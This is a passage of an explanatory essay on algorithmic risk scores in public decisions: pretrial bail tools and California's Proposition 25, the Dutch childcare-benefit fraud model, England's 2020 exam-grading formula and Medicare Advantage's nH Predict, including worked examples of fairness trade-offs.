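A small example shows why ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's conflict. Suppose police will rearrest 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A and 400 of the 1,000 in group B. These *base rates*, 50% and 40%, are close to those in ProPublica's table. Suppose also that, in both groups, a score flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

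In group A, the score correctly flags 300 people. They are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score must also wrongly flag 200 people, or 40% of the 500 in the group who will not be rearrested. In group B, it correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160, or 27% of the 600 who will not be rearrested. People who will not be rearrested are therefore one and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though nobody has treated the groups differently.

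Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that this conflict arises whenever base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version for scores that are probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their first condition was calibration, which means that in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Their other two conditions were that the average score be the same in both groups among reoffenders, and also among non-reoffenders.

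A few lines of algebra show why these conditions clash. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

and therefore

x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p)

If two groups have different base rates p but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score must predict everyone's conduct perfectly. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can almost meet all the conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. Their result applies to judges as well as to software, so abolishing the algorithm would not remove the conflict.

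Someone therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) warns that this can lead to "difficult stakeholder choices". The proof also doesn't address the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, so a calibrated score of 60% means a 60% chance of arrest. If police catch a larger share of Black offenders than of White ones, some of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and neither side's figures can show how much.

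### The case for the scores

The best evidence in favour of algorithms came from New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated what would have happened if judges had followed an algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk. In one simulation, the city could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only whether defendants would return. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

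The team could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 14 of those 80 get into trouble. The researchers have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then look up what the other 80 did, which is known because they were all released. If only ten of them got into trouble, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

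This comparison cannot show how defendants whom even lenient judges jail would behave if released. Estimates of how many more defendants a city could safely release therefore depend on assumptions about them, such as that they would behave like released defendants with similar files. So the 41.9% figure is less certain than the finding that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do. The simulations also assume that judges follow the algorithm, but real judges can overrule it.

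Other research supports the claim that judges could improve. Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and found that at least 32% of judges made choices that didn't fit any consistent weighing of costs and benefits, Courthouse News reported. An experiment by Dressel and Farid had suggested that ordinary people could predict reoffending as well as an algorithm. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people on the three other datasets it tested. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn immediately whether each prediction was correct, which is closer to how judges work.

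A city could use the gains from the algorithm in the New York study to reduce crime or to jail fewer people. A prosecutor and a public defender could therefore both want the algorithm, then disagree about the risk score above which defendants should be detained.

### The researchers' letter of 2019

The alliance that formed opposed the tools. In the summer of 2019, Barabas and colleagues sent their letter to officials in several states. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) reported that it had 27 signatories from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton. They argued that arrest records were neither a reliable nor a neutral measure of crime, since police are more likely to arrest Black and Latino people for the same conduct. They cited a finding that Black Americans aged 27 were 235% more likely than White Americans of the same age to be arrested for marijuana, although the two groups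 used it at similar rates. They concluded that no technical fix could remove such distortions and that states should turn to other reforms.

The signatories also attacked predictions of violence. In the data behind the PSA, 8% of the people whom the tool flagged for violence were arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 2% of those it did not flag. False alarms therefore far outnumbered correct warnings, but flagged people were four times as likely to be arrested for violence, so the flag does carry some information. The signatories argued separately that no tool could adequately tell one person's risk of violence from another's. They cited research which found that predictions about an individual were reliable only within very wide ranges, such as 20% to 60%, so almost everyone's range overlapped. That limits how precisely a score can describe one defendant, but the two groups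 still differ in risk. The signatories' objection to labels was stronger. A judge who reads "flagged for violence" may imagine a much higher risk than 8%, and in one experiment they cited, people who saw a label such as "high" estimated a reoffending rate more than double the true one. A court could largely fix that by printing the percentage instead, although the percentage would still describe arrests.

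Supporters of the tools replied in Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* that the statement contained inaccuracies about both the tools' weaknesses and their strengths. They thought it was worth spending money to get risk assessment right because existing practices in courtrooms and jails were harmful.

Supporters of risk scores were losing allies. More than 100 civil-rights and community groups had objected to replacing money bail with risk scores, according to The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long led the campaign for risk scores, dropped its support and wrote, "We made a mistake." Later that year, its *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) criticized the PSA's accuracy at predicting missed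 court dates, which was 0.644. This means that, given one defendant who missed court and another who did not, the tool ranks the first as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

People who wanted to keep money bail also promoted the researchers' letter. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments; 27 Leading Researchers Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), a post on a Texas blog that appears to belong to bail agents, quoted the letter's warnings about methodological flaws and its advice to turn to other reforms. The post did not mention race, which was central to the researchers' argument about arrest data.

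### SB 10 and the referendum

California lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 10 in December 2016. The original version would have required the release of most people charged with nonviolent crimes and created independent agencies to help them get to court, according to *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* (White, 2020). Human Rights Watch and the Southern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported it.

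The bill changed because Governor Jerry Brown wanted the courts behind it. Sher (2020) reported in *The American Prospect* that the sponsors adopted almost all the recommendations of a working group set up by the state's chief justice, and that the bill's grassroots supporters went months without knowing what was in the new text. The final version ended money bail and required every county to use a risk score. Courthouse News explained that low-risk defendants would go home within 24 hours, medium-risk defendants could go home under conditions, and high-risk defendants would stay in jail until their first hearing. Judges could overrule the scores, and they could also order *preventive detention*, in which a defendant cannot pay to get out. The ACLU, a sponsor of the original bill, came out against this version days before Brown signed it in August 2018.

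The bail industry then collected enough signatures to suspend the law and put it to a referendum, Proposition 25. A "yes" vote would bring SB 10 into force and a "no" vote would repeal it. Dan Walters's CalMatters column, *A strange bedfellows alliance on bail*, compared the situation to a defeat from Brown's earlier time as governor. Brown had pushed through a canal to carry water around the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta over the opposition of environmentalists and Central Valley farmers, who objected for very different reasons. The two groups joined forces, and in 1982 voters rejected the canal by two to one.

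### Two campaigns for the same vote

The bail industry and racial-justice groups campaigned separately for a "no" vote. They described the risk scores in very similar terms but disagreed about almost everything else.

| | Bail industry's campaign and its allies | Human Rights Watch and racial-justice groups |
|---|---|---|
| The scores | "Computer-based profiling" that discriminates against minorities and the poor | "Racially biased" tools that recycle the bias in police data |
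| What judges would do | Release people who go on to commit new crimes | Jail more people and leave them no way out |
| Money bail | A constitutional right | An injustice to abolish |
| The cost | A new bureaucracy that taxpayers can't afford | More money and power for probation departments |
| What should follow | Keep money bail, perhaps with changes | Release most defendants, give the rest a full hearing, ban the scores |

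The left-hand column comes mostly from the official voter guide, California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*. The president of the state NAACP (a civil-rights organisation) and the director of the Crime Victims Alliance were among those who signed the "no" argument, which quoted the sheriff of Riverside County. On one page, voters could read that the law would be even more discriminatory against African-Americans and Latinos, and would make permanent the "zero bail" policy that had freed many defendants during the coronavirus pandemic.

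Human Rights Watch also published a statement by JusticeLA, a coalition whose members included Color of Change and the union of Los Angeles County's public defenders. The coalition wrote that it "vehemently opposes" money bail but would not accept more power and funding for law enforcement in exchange for ending it. Silicon Valley De-Bug, a community group, made the technical criticism that the data used to predict risk were discriminatory because police and prosecutors had treated Black and Latino communities unfairly for generations. Some on the left came close to defending bail itself. Knock LA's *Prop 25 is Not Justice* called it a "release valve" without which defendants would be at the mercy of the court.

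Sher accused the industry of having "co-opted progressive messaging". Lex Steppling, a Los Angeles activist, told him that the movement responded with an obscenity every time the industry tried to use the movement's talking points. Some evidence supports Sher's accusation. The "no" campaign said on its website that algorithms might work for recommending songs and movies but were biased when it came to justice, and the NAACP president made the same comparison in nearly the same words in the voter guide. But the NAACP had its own record of opposing the tools, having signed the civil-rights groups' national statement against them.

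Human Rights Watch and the bail agents both claimed that the tools would rate minorities as riskier than they were. A study comparing arrests with actual offending could have confirmed or refuted this. If it had cleared the tools, Human Rights Watch would have lost one of its main objections, but the tools would still have threatened the bail agents' livelihood. In Yandle's terms, the bail agents were "bootleggers", who support a rule because they profit from it, although they made the kind of moral argument he associates with "Baptists".

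The sheriffs and the activists disagreed about whether SB 10 would empty the jails or fill them, and nobody had the evidence to settle it. The Public Policy Institute of California estimated that 142,000 people accused of misdemeanours would go free, Sher reported, but could not say how many others judges would detain. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that a risk tool would have led to more releases in San Francisco and Sonoma counties if judges had followed it. Both fears were reasonable, because courts could set their own cut-offs and judges could ignore the result.

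### Reformers who backed the measure

Other reformers shared many of these doubts but still supported a "yes" vote. In the voter guide, they argued against the existing system, saying that some 46,000 Californians were in local jails awaiting trial or sentencing because they couldn't afford bail, at a cost to taxpayers of $5 million a day. They cited Kenneth Humphrey, an elderly man accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne, who had waited in jail for nearly a year. They also stressed that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions.

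Rob Bonta, one of the bill's two main authors, admitted to White that police had over-arrested certain communities. He thought SB 36, a companion law, would address the problem by requiring *validation studies*, which check a tool's predictions against results, to be published at least every three years. This evaluation requirement had a serious gap. Colin Doyle, a Harvard lawyer who had signed the researchers' letter, told Sher that validation only tests whether a trend found in one set of data holds in another. A score trained on arrests will pass even if police arrest Westside's offenders twice as often as Eastside's in both sets.

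The reformers also argued that they might not get another chance. Bonta said of the measure, "This is our shot", and he and his co-author, Senator Robert Hertzberg, doubted that the legislature would reopen the subject after a defeat. Sam Lewis of the Anti-Recidivism Coalition would have preferred a law without risk scores, but he didn't expect to see cash bail end in his lifetime if the measure failed. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch feared that a "yes" vote would leave California stuck with the new system for at least a generation.

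The ACLU of Northern California agreed with both warnings and stayed neutral. It considered SB 10 "deeply flawed" but thought repeal could make a better law much harder to pass. The ACLU's Southern California branch opposed the measure.

Supporters lost despite spending $15 million to their opponents' $8 million, according to figures reported by Local News Matters. According to White, John Arnold, whose philanthropic organisation had developed a risk tool already used in a few California counties, gave the "yes" campaign $5 million, and his political committee added $500,000. Entities linked to Steve Ballmer, the former Microsoft chief executive, and his wife Connie gave a combined $6 million. Activists cited these donations to argue that technology companies would replace bail agents in profiting from defendants.

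### Bail and risk scores since the vote

About 56% of voters rejected Proposition 25 in November 2020. It passed in the Bay Area but failed in nearly every other Democratic-leaning county, including Los Angeles, as well as in the Republican counties of the Central Valley and the far north. Opposition therefore reached well beyond the bail industry's natural allies. Supporters blamed the split among civil-rights advocates, a year of controversy over algorithms, confusing ballot language, and the measure's place at the bottom of the ballot. The county results cannot show which of these mattered most.

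Both cash bail and risk scores remained in use after the vote. Sher noted that 50 of California's 58 counties already had risk tools by September 2017. SB 10 would have made them compulsory in every county, and its repeal removed that requirement but did not ban the tools. San Francisco had used the PSA since 2016, and Sonoma County had adopted it in 2020. The racial-justice groups had defeated a law that required risk scores, but most Californians still lived in counties that had them. SB 36, a separate law that required validation studies to be published, was not on the ballot and was unaffected by the vote.

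The next big changes to bail came from the courts. In March 2021 the California Supreme Court ruled in the case of Kenneth Humphrey, the man from the voter guide, that defendants could not be kept in jail solely because they couldn't afford bail. The ruling seems to have had little practical effect. A 2024 report from the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, cited by The Marshall Project (2026), found no evidence that the ruling had reduced bail amounts, the number of people in jail before trial or the time they spent there.

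The court went further on 30 April 2026 in *In re Kowalczyk*, the case of a man who had spent six months in jail in a dispute over a cheeseburger. The unanimous opinion limits detention before trial to the categories of defendants listed in the state constitution (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, *California Court Upholds Constitutional Pretrial Decisions*, 2026). It also generally forbids judges to set bail higher than a defendant can pay (Davis Vanguard, *California Supreme Court Clarifies Limits on Bail, Reaffirms Right to Pretrial Release*, 2026). The reason, according to the Prison Policy Initiative (2026), which campaigns against mass incarceration, is that the court treated unaffordable bail as equivalent to detention without bail. The ruling delivered part of what Human Rights Watch had asked for in 2020, without introducing a new risk score.

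Judges can still set money bail if the defendant can afford it. In July 2026, La Defensa, a member of the JusticeLA coalition that had urged a "no" vote, reported that average bail in Los Angeles was more than 15 times higher for Latinos than for White defendants. Hernández (2026) warned in *Some court-watchers say LA judges are setting higher bail for Latinos* that the figure comes with "some big caveats".

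The opposing complaint has also returned. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, argued in ABC7 San Francisco's *CA ruling making it difficult to keep repeat nonviolent offenders in custody* (2026) that the *Kowalczyk* ruling could free more repeat offenders. She cited a man accused of torturing a kitten, who was released and then missed a court date. Prosecutors will always be able to find such a case because everyone can see when a released defendant fails to appear, but defence lawyers can't identify which jailed defendants would have appeared.

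## Welfare-fraud and exam algorithms in the Netherlands and Britain, 2018 to 2021

A benefits office learns whether a claim is wrong only if someone checks it, so its records don't show which unchecked claims were wrong, much as a court's records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. The Dutch tax authority trained a risk model on such records, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the wider scandal about the authority's treatment of parents. In August 2020, British ministers abandoned a formula for assigning exam grades to students who had not sat the exams. In both countries, politicians from the governing parties joined the opposition in criticizing the government.

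### How the Dutch model chose claims

Childcare benefit covers part of what Dutch parents pay for formal childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority pays first and checks later, which makes fraud easy. In the early 2010s a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. The case increased the pressure on officials to catch fraud.

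Tax officials built the risk model in 2013. The junior finance minister later explained it in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims to find features that were more common among the incorrect ones, such as a long distance between home and nursery. Every month it gave each new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, and held back the new payment or increase until they had finished, sometimes for months.

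The model never decided who was entitled to the benefit. But until October 2019, if staff found that parents had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid, they could reject the whole claim and demand all the money back, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) acknowledged in a second letter. A family with a high score therefore risked having to repay the entire benefit, as well as a delay.

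Staff checked about 26,000 childcare claims that the model selected between 2014 and 2019. A government analysis from 2022, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compared the selected applicants with everyone who received the benefit, using data from 2015 onwards:

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Average income of applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
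| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |

Some of the income gap has an innocent explanation, because poorer families receive larger benefits and so can owe more if a claim is wrong.

Nationality was one of several dozen indicators in the tax authority's childcare model. An applicant without Dutch nationality got a higher score, while someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. The regulator ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, since the tax authority could have used less intrusive information. Staff had already dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

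Dropping nationality as an indicator seems to have made little difference. In a month of 2019 that officials examined for an advisory committee, 21.2% of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims came from people without Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. That is almost the same as the average for 2015 to 2019. Other indicators can carry much of the same information. One used in those years measured how long ago an applicant's citizen number had been activated, with the stated purpose of establishing how long the person had been in the country.

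### What only a check could reveal

Staff fed the results of their checks back into the model. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong among both single parents and couples, and staff check 200 single parents and 50 couples. They will find 20 errors in the first group and five in the second. A model that compares errors per check will rate the groups equally, but one that only counts errors will rate single parents as four times as risky. The Dutch model had some protection against this mistake, because it was also trained on correct claims and on some claims that staff had picked at random. According to the minister, nationality lost weight over the years because the model was trained on more and more correct claims from foreigners.

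The model had no such protection against bad checks. Its makers wanted it to find claims that broke the rules, but it learned from caseworkers' decisions, which followed an interpretation of the law that the government later called too strict. Staff sometimes lost documents and then cut benefits that parents were entitled to. They also checked every claim from people on a watchlist, and the model learned from those decisions too. A caseworker's decision was a proxy for an incorrect claim, as an arrest is for a crime, and people whom staff checked more closely had more errors recorded against them.

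Caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reason for a check. Hiding the score may keep a reviewer from assuming the worst on seeing a 0.9, but a reviewer who doesn't know the reason can't tell a parent what to correct. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) concluded that the system had no meaningful human oversight. The regulator also had trouble getting the facts. In July 2017 the tax authority told it that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks, and the head of the benefits office did not admit until April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete.

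The algorithm was responsible for only part of the scandal. Special teams investigated childcare agencies suspected of organising fraud, and caseworkers then checked the claims of parents who used those agencies. These parents came under suspicion mainly because of the agency they had chosen, but the staff who helped start such investigations also had the model's risk scores and could pass them on, according to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. The model did not use dual nationality, but DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the tax authority had admitted singling out some 11,000 families as dual nationals.

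### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court had meanwhile ruled on a different system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*). It let public agencies combine their records on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to detect possible fraud, and they used it in poor neighbourhoods. A group of human-rights lawyers, several privacy organisations, the trade-union federation FNV and two well-known writers sued the state. Privacy campaigners objected to linking so many files on people suspected of nothing, and the union objected to treating poor districts as suspect. None of them could inspect the model, which the state kept secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it.

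On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not forbid risk models. They objected that nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI's model worked or whether it discriminated against people from poor or immigrant backgrounds. Like Houston's teachers, the plaintiffs won without having to prove any particular score wrong.

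The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the judgment applied only to SyRI's own legislation. The benefits office kept using scores from its risk model to help choose addresses for joint inspections by several agencies until mid-July 2020, five months after the ruling.

### Omtzigt, Leijten and the fall of the cabinet

Two members of parliament led the campaign for the parents. Pieter Omtzigt was a Christian Democrat, and his party sat in Prime Minister Mark Rutte's four-party coalition. Renske Leijten belonged to the opposition Socialist Party and ran a hotline where parents reported what had happened to them. Omtzigt's persistence irritated his own side, and cabinet minutes that came out later showed ministers discussing how to restrain him. His party leader, the finance minister Wopke Hoekstra, told colleagues that they had tried to make him "see reason", according to DutchNews.nl's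 *Ministers face fresh accusations of misleading MPs over child benefit scandal* (2021).

Leijten and Omtzigt explained the scandal differently. In a lower house debate in July 2021, Leijten blamed an elite that looked down on people who needed benefits and saw them as profiteers (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*). In *Er is iets fundamenteels mis in ons land* (2021), Omtzigt blamed failed checks and balances: a parliament too close to the cabinet, courts that did not protect citizens, and interest groups that depended on state subsidies. He wanted to reform administrative law, protect whistleblowers and appoint a tax ombudsman.

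Omtzigt and Leijten both complained about secrecy. Omtzigt told parliament that ministers had answered one of his questions with "see answer 8" and repeated this for every question up to number 24. In October 2021 Leijten demanded the publication of the risk model itself, and the following month the government released more than 70 documents about it. The two suspected different causes, contempt for the poor and a failure of parliamentary control, but the same files could prove or disprove either.

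An even less likely pair criticised the algorithm's feedback. The Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* reproduces the debate of 19 January 2021, in which Klaas Dijkhoff, parliamentary leader of Rutte's centre-right VVD, warned that a self-learning system can create its own evidence. He argued that if officials check dual nationals first, they will find errors and check that group again, although they might have found just as many among carnival-goers from Brabant. Farid Azarkan of DENK, a party with many supporters from migrant families, argued in July that selection by nationality had reinforced itself in this way.

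Checks on a random sample could have confirmed or refuted both men's claim. The minister's account supports that claim only in part, because it describes nationality losing influence over time. Azarkan concluded that officials had ignored the law and engaged in ethnic profiling, while Dijkhoff would still have allowed brief extra checks on people of a particular nationality after a clear signal such as the Bulgarian fraud.

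The cabinet fell for reasons other than the model and its feedback. A committee of members from government and opposition parties, including Leijten, published its findings in December 2020 in the House of Representatives' report *Unprecedented injustice*. It concentrated on the harsh application of the law, the courts' failure to protect parents and the misleading information that ministers had given parliament. The legality of singling out dual nationals was outside its remit. On 15 January 2021, the cabinet conceded in the Minister-President's *Kabinetsreactie rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it resigned the same day.

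Parties that agreed on little else could all support the cabinet's resignation. Geert Wilders of the far-right PVV blamed Rutte personally, while Omtzigt said he had never cared about resignations because the fault lay in the whole system. The resignation also changed less than it seemed to, since Rutte's party came first again in the March election and he returned in January 2022 leading a coalition of the same four parties.

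### A formula for exams nobody sat

In March 2020 England's education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer exams because of the coronavirus. Pupils were instead to get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report by the exams regulator, Ofqual. No pupil had an actual exam result for A-levels, which are usually taken at 18 and decide university places.

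Schools submitted a grade for each pupil, using what Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, describe as their best judgement. They also ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous, so in larger classes it kept the ranking and replaced the grades with a formula based on the school's results in the previous three years:

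share getting a grade = past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

The expected shares came from pupils' earlier exams, mostly GCSEs, which they take at 16. The factor r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had.

Suppose a teacher gives Maya an A and ranks her fourth in a class of 20. At her school, 10% of past pupils got an A or A\*, the top two grades. Judging by GCSE results alone, one would have expected 20% of those past pupils to do so, and one would expect 25% of Maya's stronger class to. If every pupil has GCSE results, r is 1 and the formula gives

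10% + (25% − 20%) = 15%

That is three pupils out of 20, so Maya gets a B. If 30% of past pupils at her school had got top grades, the same sum would have given 35%, or seven pupils, and she would have got her A, even though nothing about her or her classmates was different. If one in 20 of a school's past pupils had failed, the formula could also fail a pupil whom no teacher expected to fail. Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries to keep national results close to those of earlier years, which could change the grades of pupils near a boundary.

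Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, because past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do. In slightly larger classes, the teachers' grades counted for part of the final grade. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A\* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at state comprehensives.

On 13 August Ofqual announced that the formula had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Ofqual had tested its method on the 2019 results, but no teacher rankings existed for that year, so it used the order of pupils' real exam marks. The test therefore did not account for mistakes in teachers' rankings.

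### Labour and Conservative objections

The Labour leader, Keir Starmer, and his education spokeswoman, Kate Green, argued that the formula penalised pupils from poorer areas for their schools' past results. They wanted the government to use the teachers' grades.

In July the Commons education committee, chaired by the Conservative Robert Halfon, had warned that the method might harm disadvantaged pupils and urged Ofqual to publish it. After the results came out, George Freeman, a former Conservative minister, called the affair a shambles, and Penny Mordaunt, who was still in the government, wrote that bright pupils who had already lost so much must be able to take their next step. Conservatives tended to talk about able individuals denied what they had earned, while Labour talked about inequality between classes. Both complaints applied to Maya. Proof that pupils like her would have got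 a B in the exam would have answered both, but nobody could supply it. Ofqual offered exams that autumn, but few pupils took them, and they came after months of disrupted schooling.

A party's position depended more on whether it was in power than on its doctrine. In Scotland, where the Scottish National Party governed, the Conservatives had attacked a method similar to the English formula and backed Labour's attempt to remove the education secretary. The Scottish government gave way on 11 August, which made the English formula harder to defend.

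Williamson reversed course on 17 August. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). About 38% of A-level entries in England received an A or A\*, up from about 25% in 2019. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although it had done what Ofqual designed it to do under instructions from ministers to limit grade inflation.

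In January 2021 Williamson cancelled exams again and promised to trust teachers instead of algorithms. That summer 70% of private-school entries got an A or A\*, compared with 39% at comprehensives. Removing the formula had resolved the complaint about individual pupils like Maya, but it did not close the gap between schools, which Labour had objected to.

### The case for ranking people somehow

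Defenders of both systems could reply that someone had to choose. Dutch caseworkers could not check every claim, and the minister said the model was meant to catch mistakes before parents ran up large debts. If its scores were accurate probabilities, 100 random checks would have found about five errors, while 100 checks of claims scored at 0.8 would have found about 80. Random selection would also have delayed payments to many more honest parents.

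This is a strong argument for targeting checks, but it does not justify reclaiming a year's benefit over a small error or refusing to tell parents why they were under suspicion. It is also compatible with reserving some checks for a random sample, as the government's own analysis recommended in 2022. In September 2021 the benefits office began a trial of a more open design on 500 housing-benefit claims. It used fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. Caseworkers knew why they had received a claim and told the applicant the reason.

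Ofqual's defence is harder to rebut, because there were no exam results to check its grades against. Teachers' grades were guesses too, and using them unadjusted let the pupils of generous teachers take university places from the pupils of strict ones. Critics never agreed on a better formula, and after the reversal they no longer needed one.

### Dutch registers and regulators after the scandal

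The Dutch government responded in 2021 with a human-rights impact assessment for algorithms, a questionnaire that officials work through before using one. It opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, and in January 2023 the data protection regulator gained a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The regulator had already fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the processing of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

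The first two safeguards had little legal force. Amnesty International (2023) was still calling for the assessment and the register to become mandatory. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government, some of them only experiments, and found 5% of them in the register. Agreement across parties on what had gone wrong was more durable. Members of parties ranging from the VVD to the radical-left BIJ1 jointly drafted the conclusions of a second inquiry into fraud policy, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024).

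Supervision has been more active, though not necessarily more effective. According to press reports cited in Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the regulator examined the tax authority's algorithms in 2025 and found that half of them, more than 50, lacked justification and discriminated. The tax authority considered this an exaggeration, because the regulator's letter only questioned whether the algorithms were legal. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, complained that the regulator was advising the tax authority instead of enforcing the law. In July, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2025) told parliament that the regulator had also investigated RAM, a large tax database, and six similar systems. RAM held people's first and second nationalities, the kind of data at the centre of the childcare scandal.

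By then both leaders of the campaign had left parliament, Leijten in 2023 and Omtzigt in April 2025. Families still struggle to find out what officials recorded about them. In March 2026 the lower house held a debate on parents who were losing out because the tax authority had not given them their files (Tweede Kamer, *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*, 2026).

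### Britain's transparency standard

Britain's lasting change was a disclosure rule. In November 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, recommended that public bodies be required to publish details of algorithms that influence important decisions about people. Its chair, Roger Taylor, had also chaired Ofqual during the exam crisis. The centre had begun its review before the pandemic, so the case for disclosure predated the exam formula, which strengthened it.

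A year later the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for agencies to explain what a tool does, why they use it and how people oversee it. Use was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers made it compulsory for central departments. They did this by policy, not statute, so a later government can drop the requirement without asking Parliament. Departments were slow to comply, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 records by that January.

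The standard also requires less than the exam critics wanted. Ofqual published its detailed formula on results day. Outsiders found its faults within hours, but that was too late for pupils whose universities had already seen their grades. Halfon's committee had wanted the formula published a month earlier. A record published after a department starts using a tool would repeat that delay.

Parliament has since loosened a related protection through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations leave significant decisions entirely to software in more cases. They must tell the people affected, and let them contest the decision and have a human intervene. The Act's main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026.

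## Algorithms that deny health coverage, 2023 to 2026

American health insurers often face demands that humans, not software, make important decisions, and they usually reply that humans already do. Many insurers require doctors to get their approval, called *prior authorization*, before giving certain treatments. Traditional Medicare, the federal programme that pays directly for the care of people aged 65 and over, has rarely required it. But more than half of those eligible for Medicare now belong to *Medicare Advantage* plans, in which the government pays private insurers a set amount per member. These plans made nearly 53 million prior-authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

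An insurer that receives a fixed payment keeps more of it when members use less care. Skilled nursing facilities, where patients get daily nursing or therapy after leaving hospital, are an obvious place to look for savings. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023.

### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth Group, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, reviews these stays through naviHealth, a company it bought in May 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function the patient will regain and how much therapy that will take. It also shows where similar patients went afterwards. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes these forecasts as a planning aid, because staff who know roughly when a patient will leave can arrange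 home care or order safety equipment in time.

Suppose ten similar patients stayed 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 17, 19, 21, 24 and 29 days. Their average stay is 17 days, which is a sensible basis for planning. But if an insurer stopped paying at day 17, the four patients who needed longer would lose a total of 25 days of care.

Length of stay is also a proxy target, as medical spending was in the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. It records when past patients left, and some may have left because their insurer stopped paying. If an insurer stopped paying for all ten patients at day 17, their average stay would fall to 14.5 days. A model trained on those stays would predict shorter stays for the next ten patients, even if they were just as ill. Nobody would know how the four longest-staying patients would have recovered with full coverage.

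### How a forecast can limit care

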